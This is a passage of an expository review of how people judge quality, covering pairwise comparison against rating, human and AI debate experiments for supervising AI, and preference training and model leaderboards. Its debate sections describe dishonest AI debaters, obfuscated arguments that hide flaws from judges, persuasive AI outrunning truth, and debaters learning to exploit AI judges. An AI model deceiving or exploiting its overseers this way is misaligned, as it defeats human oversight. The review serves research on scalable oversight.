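Before collecting the data, Gienapp and colleagues tested the plan on 20 sets of 32 arguments from Habernal and Gurevych. They compared the rankings it produced with the ranking from all five workers' choices on every pair. With one worker judging every pair, the correlation was 0.95. With one worker per pair and only 176 judgements per set, 7% of the full number, it was 0.82. When two workers judged each pair, the same 176 judgements covered fewer pairs and the correlation was 0.78, so paying for new pairs worked better than paying for second opinions.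 These correlations are somewhat inflated because the sampled choices also contribute to the ranking used for comparison.

With no agreement figure, the main safeguard was recruiting workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks. Ocampo and colleagues found that the best of twelve language models matched the workers' choices with a kappa of 0.49, but agreement with a model can't substitute for a second human opinion.

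Gienapp and colleagues estimate that having five workers rate every argument would have cost about $150 for each aspect of quality, compared with the $269 they spent on comparisons. They argue that the ratings would have been much worse, citing the low agreement in earlier studies. But they didn't collect ratings, and the earlier studies used different raters, scales and arguments. Having a second worker judge a few hundred of the pairs would have been worth the small extra cost, to find out how reliable the choices were.

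### Image captions

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* had eight people perform three tasks with ten questions each. They rated from 1 to 5 how well single captions described their pictures, compared captions of different pictures, and compared two captions of the same picture. The researchers then turned each person's ratings into choices, leaving out captions the person had rated the same.

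Kappa was 0.69 for choices derived from ratings, 0.85 for comparisons across pictures, and 0.78 for comparisons within one picture. The 0.85 is a poor guide because earlier raters had scored the captions in those pairs an average of 2.57 points apart on a 1-to-5 scale. Seven of the eight participants gave identical answers to all ten questions, and the eighth differed on two.

The comparisons within one picture are a fairer test, since the average gap there was 1.16 points, against about 1.39 among all possible pairs in the rating task. Comparing still did better, by 0.78 to 0.69, even though leaving out tied ratings probably helped rating. But the difference rests on ten questions and eight people, and the two tasks used different captions. Comparing was also barely faster, at about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2 for rating.

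The same researchers trained one program on ratings and another on an equal number of choices. The program trained on ratings picked the better of two captions for a picture 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the one trained on choices. However, the researchers calculated the choices from the ratings instead of asking people to compare captions, so the result doesn't show whether people are more reliable at rating or comparing.

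### School essays and adaptive pairing

Teachers can also mark schoolwork by comparing pieces in pairs, a method researchers call comparative judgement. A teacher sees two essays, chooses the better one and moves on to another pair. A program then combines many teachers' choices into a single scale.

A 2019 meta-analysis by San Verhavert and colleagues covered 49 assessments of this kind. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two essays, a set of 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

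Reliability here doesn't mean how often two teachers agree. It is an estimate of how much of the spread between essays on the final scale reflects real differences:

reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities − error variance) / variance of the estimated qualities

To save time, some systems choose the pairs adaptively. After a few rounds, the program mostly pairs essays with similar provisional scores, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. Tom Bramley used simulations in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) to show that choosing pairs this way inflates the reliability figure.

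Suppose, for example, that all the essays are equally good and the teachers choose at random. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, so the program gives them high provisional scores and starts pairing them with one another. When one lucky essay beats another, its score rises further because its opponent is rated as strong. For the same reason, a loss lowers its score only slightly. If the program chose opponents at random instead, the lucky essays would face ordinary ones, lose about half the time, and drift back towards the middle. Adaptive pairing preserves the accidental differences, and the formula can then count the extra spread in scores as real differences in quality.

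The caption paper cites Bramley's study to support the reliability of comparing, but the study is mainly a warning about how people measure that reliability. An organiser can avoid the problem by fixing the pairs in advance, or by having two separate groups of teachers judge the same essays and correlating the results. Without such a check, a reliability of 0.9 reported by an adaptive system may reflect the pairing as well as the teachers' judgement.

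### Paintings, with the same experts and a rubric

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* provides the best test of whether comparing still works better than rating under the conditions most favourable to rating. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert rated and compared the same paintings.

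To help the experts rate well, the researchers gave them a rubric describing each level of the scale from 1 to 5, and reference paintings for the levels that they could look at throughout. The experts rated all 50 paintings in their genre, rested for two days, and then compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs. They could declare ties.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they rated them singly. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings agree on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. But each expert rated a painting only once on each quality and saw it in about 24 comparisons, so some of the advantage comes from averaging many more judgements.

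To compare single judgements, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs:

| | Direct comparisons | Choices derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four experts agreed | 65.6% | 52.7% |

Comparing still produces higher chance-corrected agreement than scoring, but the difference is modest, and it appeared in 12 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Rater offset can't explain the difference, because it cancels out within each expert's ratings. The coarse five-level scale might explain some of it. Experts must often give the same score to two paintings that look slightly different, and a tie from one expert counts as disagreement with another who scored one painting higher. The fixed order of the tasks may also have raised agreement in the comparisons,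 because the experts had already studied and scored all the paintings before comparing them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of familiarity.

The experts used the scale differently even though they had a rubric and reference paintings. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 in 10% of judgements, while another gave them in 81%. Good instructions may reduce such differences, but an organiser shouldn't assume the differences will disappear. Detailed criteria also didn't make scoring reliable in Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers.

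The case for rating is much stronger when time matters. The fifteen experts spent about 7 hours in total on rating (roughly 28 minutes each) and 108 hours on comparing (roughly 7 hours each). The correlation between two experts' rankings averaged 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two experts' ratings would raise the second figure to about 0.77. Two experts who each spend half an hour rating should therefore produce a slightly more reliable ranking than one expert who spends 7 hours comparing.

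This calculation assumes that the second expert is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes. It may also make comparing look worse than it is, because the experts probably made more comparisons than they needed. In a trial run with a language model as the judge, the ranking had nearly settled well before 612 pairs. Even with a quarter as many comparisons, each expert would have needed almost two hours.

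Ratings also linked the scores to the meaning of the scale, which comparisons couldn't do. The researchers used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The two sets of scores differed by 0.282 points on average, and by 0.157 when both methods were anchored with a few paintings that the experts had rated consistently. They recommend using comparisons to rank items and ratings to place them on the scale.

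Comparing tended to have a larger advantage for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. If the same is true of arguments, comparing should help reviewers most in judging an objection's overall strength, and less in judging something narrower, such as whether it is clear. Testing this would require the same experts to rate and compare the same arguments, with a rubric and equal time for each task. None of the argument collections described here meets those conditions.

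## Judges who read opposing arguments before answering a question

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Marcoci's raters only had to say which of two rationales justified its answer better, but a debate judge has to pick the correct answer, so researchers can test whether reading the arguments makes judges more accurate.

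### Arguments that made no difference

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested 194 Mechanical Turk workers on QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Workers had 90 seconds to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. They could look through the whole story in every condition, and in some they also saw short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, either alone or with an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer. Writers earned a bonus whenever a worker chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

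Judges were more accurate when they had the quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help. Their accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. It was 72% to 74% with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with the quotations and arguments.

Workers may have paid the arguments little attention. They took a median of 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without. Three seconds is too short to read two such arguments, so workers must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while, because they didn't trust them.

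The writers hadn't replied to each other either. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, the same team therefore added rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They could abstain, and partway through the researchers changed the payments to make abstaining more attractive. The percentages in the last two columns leave out abstentions:

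| | Correct, no arguments | Correct, arguments | Correct when they answered, no arguments | Correct when they answered, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement, weak incentive to abstain | 74.8% | 72.8% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| Second judgement, with rebuttals | 74.8% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| First judgement, strong incentive to abstain | 63.3% | 60.6% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Second judgement, with rebuttals | 66.7% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 82.9% |

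Judges never did better with arguments than without them, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit or harm.

### Judging one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each judge saw only part of it. The experiment worked like this:

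1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false.
2. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals.
3. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.
4. The researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

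Judges who saw only the main claim performed at chance, guessing 20 of 51 claims correctly. The method classified 65% of claims correctly with quotations for and against, and 69% with smaller claims as well.

These figures are weak evidence, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the results. Under two other settings, the largest trees scored 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Even the setting that gave 69% accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

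One of the judges' mistakes involved a false claim that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. A supporting claim was that he was excited the film was spreading, when he was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this difference. The expert who wrote the rebuttal couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no single quotation showed what was missing.

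### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used QuALITY questions, but its judges couldn't read the story. The debaters had read it and could show judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Because the stories were fictional, judges started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each side a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

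The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in both formats. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4 for consultancies.

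When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the GPT-4 of 2023 was bad at defending wrong answers and often repeated itself. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared.

A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is also out of date, to generate 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In the original QuALITY research, people who had read the story scored 89% on the hard questions, though Khan and colleagues expect readers to do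 better on the subset they used.

The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, partly because they agreed with one another. This selection may have raised the accuracy figures for every method, but it wouldn't explain why debate beat consultancy.

### How much comes from seeing both sides

A consultancy judge accepts or rejects one person's case, while a debate judge chooses between two. These experiments therefore provide evidence on whether comparing arguments is more reliable than judging them one at a time. But debate also lets each side rebut the other, so its advantage could come from the comparison, the rebuttals, or both.

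The signal detection calculation used earlier for Trouche's participants gives a rough way to separate them. In Michael's experiment, dishonest human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that the honest ones convinced the judge about 88% of the time. How well judges told good cases from bad ones is then

d = z(0.88) − z(0.40) = 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43

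where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. Someone who sees one good case and one bad case should pick the good one with the probability that corresponds to d/√2 = 1.01 standard deviations, which is 84%. The debate judges scored 84% too. So seeing both sides could account for the whole advantage, without any help from rebuttals.

The match doesn't prove that rebuttals are useless. Each debater had half as much space per turn as a consultant, so rebuttals may have made up for shorter cases. The calculation also assumes that the two sides' arguments mislead the judge independently, which may be false when both draw on the same story.

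Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some further evidence from language-model judges. The judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, although neither side can answer the other in a one-turn debate. However, they were more accurate with models trained to win one-turn debates than with pairs of models trained as consultants, even though they saw the same format. The training apparently changed what the models argued.

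### Judges who already have an opinion

Most reviewers already have an opinion when they come to a real question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning AI advisers. The advisers, versions of GPT-4o, had access to relevant sources and cited them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

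| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The paper's abstract presents these gaps as improvements due to debate and says that debate helped mainstream judges most.

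A single consultant often misled judges. When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the right answer 75% of the time. Across all consultancies, judges ended up siding with the consultant about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. By the same signal detection calculation, judges should pick the right side of a pair 68% of the time, close to the 70% they achieved with debate.

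The most recent experiment used questions further from everyday knowledge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about ten scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned answer in three turns of up to 100 words, with no private source text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

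The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. Only about 92 people judged these debates, based on the percentages. Before any intervention, they scored about 10 points below the consultancy group, so some of their gain may simply be recovery from an unlucky start. In two other conditions, where people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, reading raised accuracy by 11 and 4 points. The average gain across the three conditions, about 10 points, seems more realistic. With so few judges, even 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. Domain experts also didn't check the statements that the researchers counted as true.

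Combining judges' votes helped more than having judges talk to each other. Weighting each person's vote by their confidence gave 65.3% accuracy after the debates, compared with 45.8% before. When groups discussed a debate they had all read, accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Mercier's research on group reasoning suggests that discussion should help more, but these participants had already read both sides' arguments and may have had little to add.

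When other AI models judged the same debates, the results were mixed, and some models became less accurate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for human judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, including mathematics and coding. But Carro and colleagues point out that when the debaters in that study had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Results from AI judges are a poor guide to human reviewers, since people improved in the 2026 experiment while many of the models didn't.

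In practice, reviewers often know which answer the AI system prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 online participants that a model, a version of GPT-4, was correct most of the time. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the others only chatted with it. Reading both sides improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. When a model is right three quarters of the time, a 3-point loss on the questions it gets right cancels out a 9-point gain on the questions it gets wrong.

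### Why some experiments found a benefit

| Experiment | What the judge had to go on | Without arguments | With arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for 5 minutes, quotations | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations the debaters chose | About 50% (even starting odds) | 84% |
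| Khan and colleagues | Quotations the debaters chose | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Own knowledge, sources the debaters cited | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Own knowledge | 41% | 58% |

The clearest difference is in how much information the judges had. Arguments raised accuracy most when judges couldn't see the story and so had little to go on. When judges could consult the story and had useful quotations, arguments added nothing. This weakens the claim that judging is easier than writing, because if judging arguments were much easier than working out an answer, judges with the story should have benefited too. The large gains show that judges can make good use of facts that other people select, which is valuable, but they don't show that judges can recognise better reasoning.

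Verified quotations probably matter a lot. Khan's team says that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Neither Michael's nor Khan's team showed human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so it's unclear how much of the 84% and 88% accuracy depends on the debaters' reasoning. A pilot for Parrish's two-turn study did hide the story at first and show quotations with or without arguments, but the team used it to choose judges and set the time limit. Quotations can't explain everything, because human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. Judges seem to need both sides to have a chance to choose the evidence.

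Quotations help less with conceptual questions. A debater can quote the premises about Aunt Dahlia, but everyone already has them, and the dispute is about what follows from them. Michael's team warns that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions, and none of these experiments tested debate on a question without a known answer.

Debaters' skill also affects the results. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In Khan's tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants became more persuasive. A persuasive consultant may be defending the wrong answer, whereas persuasive debaters can expose each other's mistakes.

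Extra time seems to matter less. Arguments still did not help when the limit was raised from 90 seconds to five minutes and the judges were stronger. Khan's judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or could ask questions during it. But stopping too early can hurt accuracy. In a third of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round or right after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond.

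### Help from one side

A simpler option is to give the reviewer an AI assistant that doesn't argue for both answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model before answering hard questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

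Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data and found a less encouraging explanation. People could have scored higher than either they or the model would alone by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy requires no ability to tell good arguments from bad, and it becomes less useful as models can answer everything their reviewers can. The reanalysis also found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

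An assistant can also look only for faults. In Saunders, Yeh and colleagues' *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people reviewed answers with or without critiques written by a model. Those who had the critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, especially minor ones, without taking noticeably longer. More than half of the critiques they wrote drew on the model's, and there were about as many of these as unaided reviewers wrote in total, so reviewers with help reported less than twice as many flaws.

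Reviewers who were given critiques found more flaws and rated answers lower, but they may only have become stricter, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. To test this, an organiser would have to include answers that experts had already found sound and check whether the critiques lowered those ratings too.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a set of collections in which experts marked the errors in flawed answers, reports that the location of an error can be ambiguous even to experts, and even when both the correct and the flawed answer are known. It also found that the leading models of the time matched or exceeded a conservative estimate of expert performance on most of its collections. A reviewer may therefore be less able than the assistant to check the assistant's critiques.

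### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described a deeper problem for debate, which she called obfuscated arguments, in a 2020 post. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but still be unable to show the judge which step fails.

If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and the honest debater can only guess which step to challenge, the challenge will hit the flaw 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and may well become more confident in the false conclusion. Ought's rule of rejecting an argument if any step fails doesn't help, because judges still have to recognise the bad step.

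The judge could instead distrust long arguments in general. If each step of a 100-step argument has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a judge who reasons this way will also reject sound long arguments, including most hard proofs.

Michael's team discusses a similar case, in which the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge to follow. They hope the judge will remain uncertain rather than confidently choose the wrong answer. That would be a tolerable failure, but their own data give reason to doubt that judges will stay uncertain. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

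In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed different rules to deal with the problem. One AI system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the exact flaw. The proposal is theoretical and depends on assumptions about the arguments. None of the human experiments described here tested it.

### When persuasion outruns truth

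The other main worry is that a sufficiently persuasive AI system could convince a judge regardless of the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the human persuaders included world-championship debaters who could choose their issues and research them in advance. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

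This advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts did as well as an AI system that had to write messages of human length at human speed. This suggests limiting how much the AI may write as a simple precaution. The debate experiments already did this. Khan's transcripts had at most 900 words, and Carro's debaters had 100 words per turn, so their results may not hold for debates without such limits.

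Persuasion in a one-to-one conversation is closer to consultancy than to debate. Making both debaters more persuasive needn't mislead the judge if persuasive skill helps the honest side at least as much as the dishonest one. Khan and colleagues' results with AI judges fit this. But the debaters in those tests were trained in a way that encouraged honesty, and they could prove that their quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

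Later experiments have trained models on judges' verdicts, so the models can learn what misleads a judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which such training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses. It is unknown whether debaters given similar training would find human judges easier or harder to exploit. A fair test would give honest and dishonest debaters equal practice against human judges, then measure accuracy on questions where neither side has a text to quote.

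## Pairwise review of AI outputs in training and public rankings

Debates take time to run. Pairwise comparison, where a reviewer picks the better of two answers to the same request, is a simpler way to use human judgement. AI developers use these choices to train models, and public websites use them to rank models.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Their version of preference training has three steps, which developers can repeat:

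1. Reviewers read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better summary. The published collection contains 64,832 comparisons.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a post and one summary, and outputs a number.
3. The first model writes new summaries, and a reinforcement learning program adjusts it so that its summaries get higher numbers from the reward model.

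The second step uses the logarithmic form of the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1, it predicts that a reviewer will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the reviewer's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reviewer chose A and 1.31 if the reviewer chose B, so unexpected choices change the reward model most.

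These predictions depend only on differences between scores, so Stiennon and colleagues had to pick a zero point. They set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

In the third step, the model doesn't simply maximise the score. Its full reward is

reward = score − β × log(probability of the summary under the new model / probability under the original model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from always writing in one style. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model has seen, since its scores may mean little for very different text.

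### Why the designers wanted comparisons

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had already used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. People typically answered in three to five seconds.

They did not rely on demonstrations because they wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. This is a version of the claim that judging is easier than producing. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two clips looks more like one. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach new behaviours of this kind.

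They preferred comparisons to scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning. They didn't claim that comparisons were more accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues objected to demonstrations for different reasons. A model that learns by imitating human summaries gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing an unusual synonym, and it learns to imitate bad summaries along with good ones. After preference training, reviewers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length. This shows that people's choices can improve a model beyond the texts it started from. But Reddit users wrote those texts, not the reviewers, so the result doesn't show that the reviewers were better at judging than at writing. Stiennon and colleagues address the choice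 between comparisons and scores only in a footnote citing other research.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Reviewers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the earlier GPT-3 about as often as the reviewers who had supplied it. So the models probably hadn't just learned the tastes of their own reviewers, though they could have learned mistakes that both groups make.

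### How closely reviewers agreed

In the summary project, hired reviewers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. If everyone chose each side equally often, these rates correspond to chance-corrected agreement of 0.54 and 0.46. The difference is within the margin of error, but the figures suggest that carelessness among hired reviewers wasn't the main cause of disagreement. The researchers had also trained the hired reviewers to apply the researchers' standards and gave them regular feedback.

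Later figures are no higher, although the tasks differ. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, sixteen reviewers with university degrees compared pairs of answers, and each pair was judged four times. Agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of request. To qualify, each reviewer had to judge at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly.

Training has to allow for reviewers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they changed the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. This limits the loss from any one answer to about 3, whereas a mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would otherwise produce a loss of about 10. A few careless answers therefore distort the reward model less.

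*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) includes a rare test of single-answer and pairwise review on the same outputs. Two reviewers judged 119 examples. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a single answer was acceptable, but only 72% on which of two answers was better, counting it as half an agreement when just one of them declared a tie. The higher figure for single answers may only reflect more agreement by chance. If both reviewers accepted 80% of answers, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and their agreement corrected for chance would be 0.50. For pairs, assuming 50% chance agreement gives 0.44. The true rates of acceptance and ties could easily reverse that small gap.

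### Comparisons alongside rubrics and tests

Recent projects often combine comparisons with other methods. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of AI responses in 47 language varieties for Meta. Reviewers saw two responses side by side but rated each from 1 to 5, following a written rubric for one quality such as fluency or tone. The researchers then trained AI judges on these ratings and used one of them as a reward model to train another model. Human raters found that the trained model had improved, but AI evaluators overestimated the gain by 0.6 points.

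In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) used a checklist to test whether stories written by language models met explicit requirements, such as including a certain phrase. They scored writing quality separately and collected direct preferences in another small study. Such a checklist can't settle whether the plot makes sense, so someone still has to judge that.

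These projects show that a comparison between answers no longer has to consist of a single overall choice. Because they are research projects, they don't establish how much commercial training still relies on human comparisons.

### Public rankings from users' votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by their users' votes. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The user can instead declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. The site then uses a Bradley-Terry model to combine the votes into one scale.

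How ties are counted can change the apparent gap between models. Suppose 40 users vote for model A, 20 vote for model B, and 40 declare a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives A 60% of the wins, while leaving ties out gives A 67%. On the Elo scale used in chess, 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points and 67% to a lead of about 120.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, criticised LMArena for letting some developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and choose which results to publish. The study counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that it invites all developers to submit models, and that one developer choosing to submit more is not unfair to another.

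That reply addresses access but not selection. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the top version will on average score about 20 points above its true level. Collecting fresh votes after release would remove this inflation, but not the advantage of having picked the version that voters like best, which may not be the most accurate.

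The way pairwise rankings are calculated affects the results even without biased voters. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared rankings based on average performance with rankings from simulated contests, each won by the model whose output was closer to the correct answer.

Averages gave more reliable rankings overall, but contests were better at recognizing strong models despite their rare but serious errors. When the researchers added long random strings to 5% of some models' texts, two measures of average error ranked those models near the bottom, while the pairwise ranking barely changed. Suppose one model is slightly better than another on 95 questions and disastrously worse on five. It wins 95% of contests, however bad the five failures are. That result may be sensible for someone who wants a pleasant writing assistant,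 but it would be dangerous for someone choosing a model to give medical advice.

Contests also favoured overconfident models on some tasks. When models estimated the probability that a comment was abusive, a model that answered 1 would beat one that answered 0.9 whenever the comment was abusive. The overconfident model would lose badly when it was wrong, but a bad loss counted the same as a narrow one. Rounding predictions to 0 or 1 removed this advantage but produced ties in 88% of contests, and rankings with so many ties needed far more comparisons to settle.

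Levtsov and Ustalov recommend pairwise comparison mainly where quality is hard to define, as with generated text. But they calculated the winners from known answers, so their experiments did not test whether human voters pick the right one.

### Length, confidence and flattery

Wen and colleagues point out that votes like these often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on them. These users may rely on whatever is easiest to notice.

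Length is one such cue. Stiennon and colleagues limited the human-written summaries to a narrow range of lengths, but their models still learned to write longer ones. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only on demonstrations. Part of that advantage may be legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more. The same difficulty arose in Yang and colleagues' 2026 study, where lawyers were much worse at picking the better document when length no longer helped them.

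In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers rate answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether the same answers contained each of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, presumably because checking facts takes effort.

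In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

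Ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. The correlation alone doesn't establish which caused the other, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The mismatch between the workers' error counts and the researchers' is better evidence that the workers made a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't a neutral standard, but they had no obvious reason to overlook errors specifically in cautious answers.

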